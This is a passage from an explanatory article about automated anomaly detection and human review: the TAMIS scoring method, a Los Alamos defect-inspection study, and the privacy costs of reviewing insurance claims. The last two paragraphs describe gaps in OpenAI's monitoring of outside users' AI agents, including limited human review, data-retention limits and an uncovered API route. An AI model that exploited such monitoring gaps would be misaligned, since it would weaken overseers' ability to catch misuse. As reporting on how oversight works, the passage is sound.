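TAMIS then compares each feature with about three years of history. One of its two scores measures how common similar values have been. The other measures how far a value goes beyond past extremes:

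score = 0.5^(K − 1) − r × 0.5^K

K is 1 for a new record, 2 for a value that would be the second highest or lowest, and so on. For a new record, r is the old range divided by the new one. If a flow rate has always been between 20 and 100, a reading of 140 gives r = 80 / 120 and a score of 0.67, while a reading of 101 scores 0.51. A value scores zero if it isn't among the ten highest or ten lowest. Another model, trained on days that experts have labelled, combines the two scores.

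Those labels cover 6,931 days, 376 of them anomalous. Vautier and colleagues report that TAMIS offered the best balance of accuracy and speed among the methods they compared. However, for each day they tested, they trained the combining model on all the other labelled days, including later ones that would not be available in daily use. One of the three datasets contains only 12 anomalies, so each one missed lowers recall on that dataset by about eight percentage points.

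Vautier and colleagues also acknowledge that using past labels to choose features may favour faults that experts have already seen over rare but critical ones. The insurer had the same blind spot. The artificial faults reduce it, but they are limited to faults that someone thought to create.

An inspection tool developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes specialised metal parts, uses software to check people's judgements as well. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that highlight possible defects in photographs. Inspectors can accept, reject or redraw each highlighted area, and make the final decision. The researchers also ran the models on photographs that people had already labelled normal, and marked for expert review any that at least six models flagged. Requiring six makes sense because individual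 models were erratic. One scored 0.86 out of 1 on parts photographed in one colour profile and 0.17 on another. But a defect that fewer than six models flag will stay labelled as normal.

### Costs and privacy

Increasing coverage also exposes more people's files to human or automated review. If the insurer's handlers read only flagged cases, they open 1,000 files a month. A random audit adds the files of 200 customers nobody suspected. A language-model reviewer would read all 100,000 files, including medical and bank details, and might send them to another company's servers. The insurer could remove names and claims histories first, but that would make it harder to detect that one repair firm had sent the same photograph of a stained ceiling for a dozen policyholders.

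OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for outside users of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Some customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, which OpenAI acknowledges can limit the context available to its monitors. The system does not cover one of the two main ways developers can send requests to OpenAI.

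Where it can, the software pauses a suspicious conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams, so an expert can review each case if the business employs one. Otherwise, the user reviews the alert, and may not know what the agent was supposed to do on the systems it reached, or may have told it to access them.
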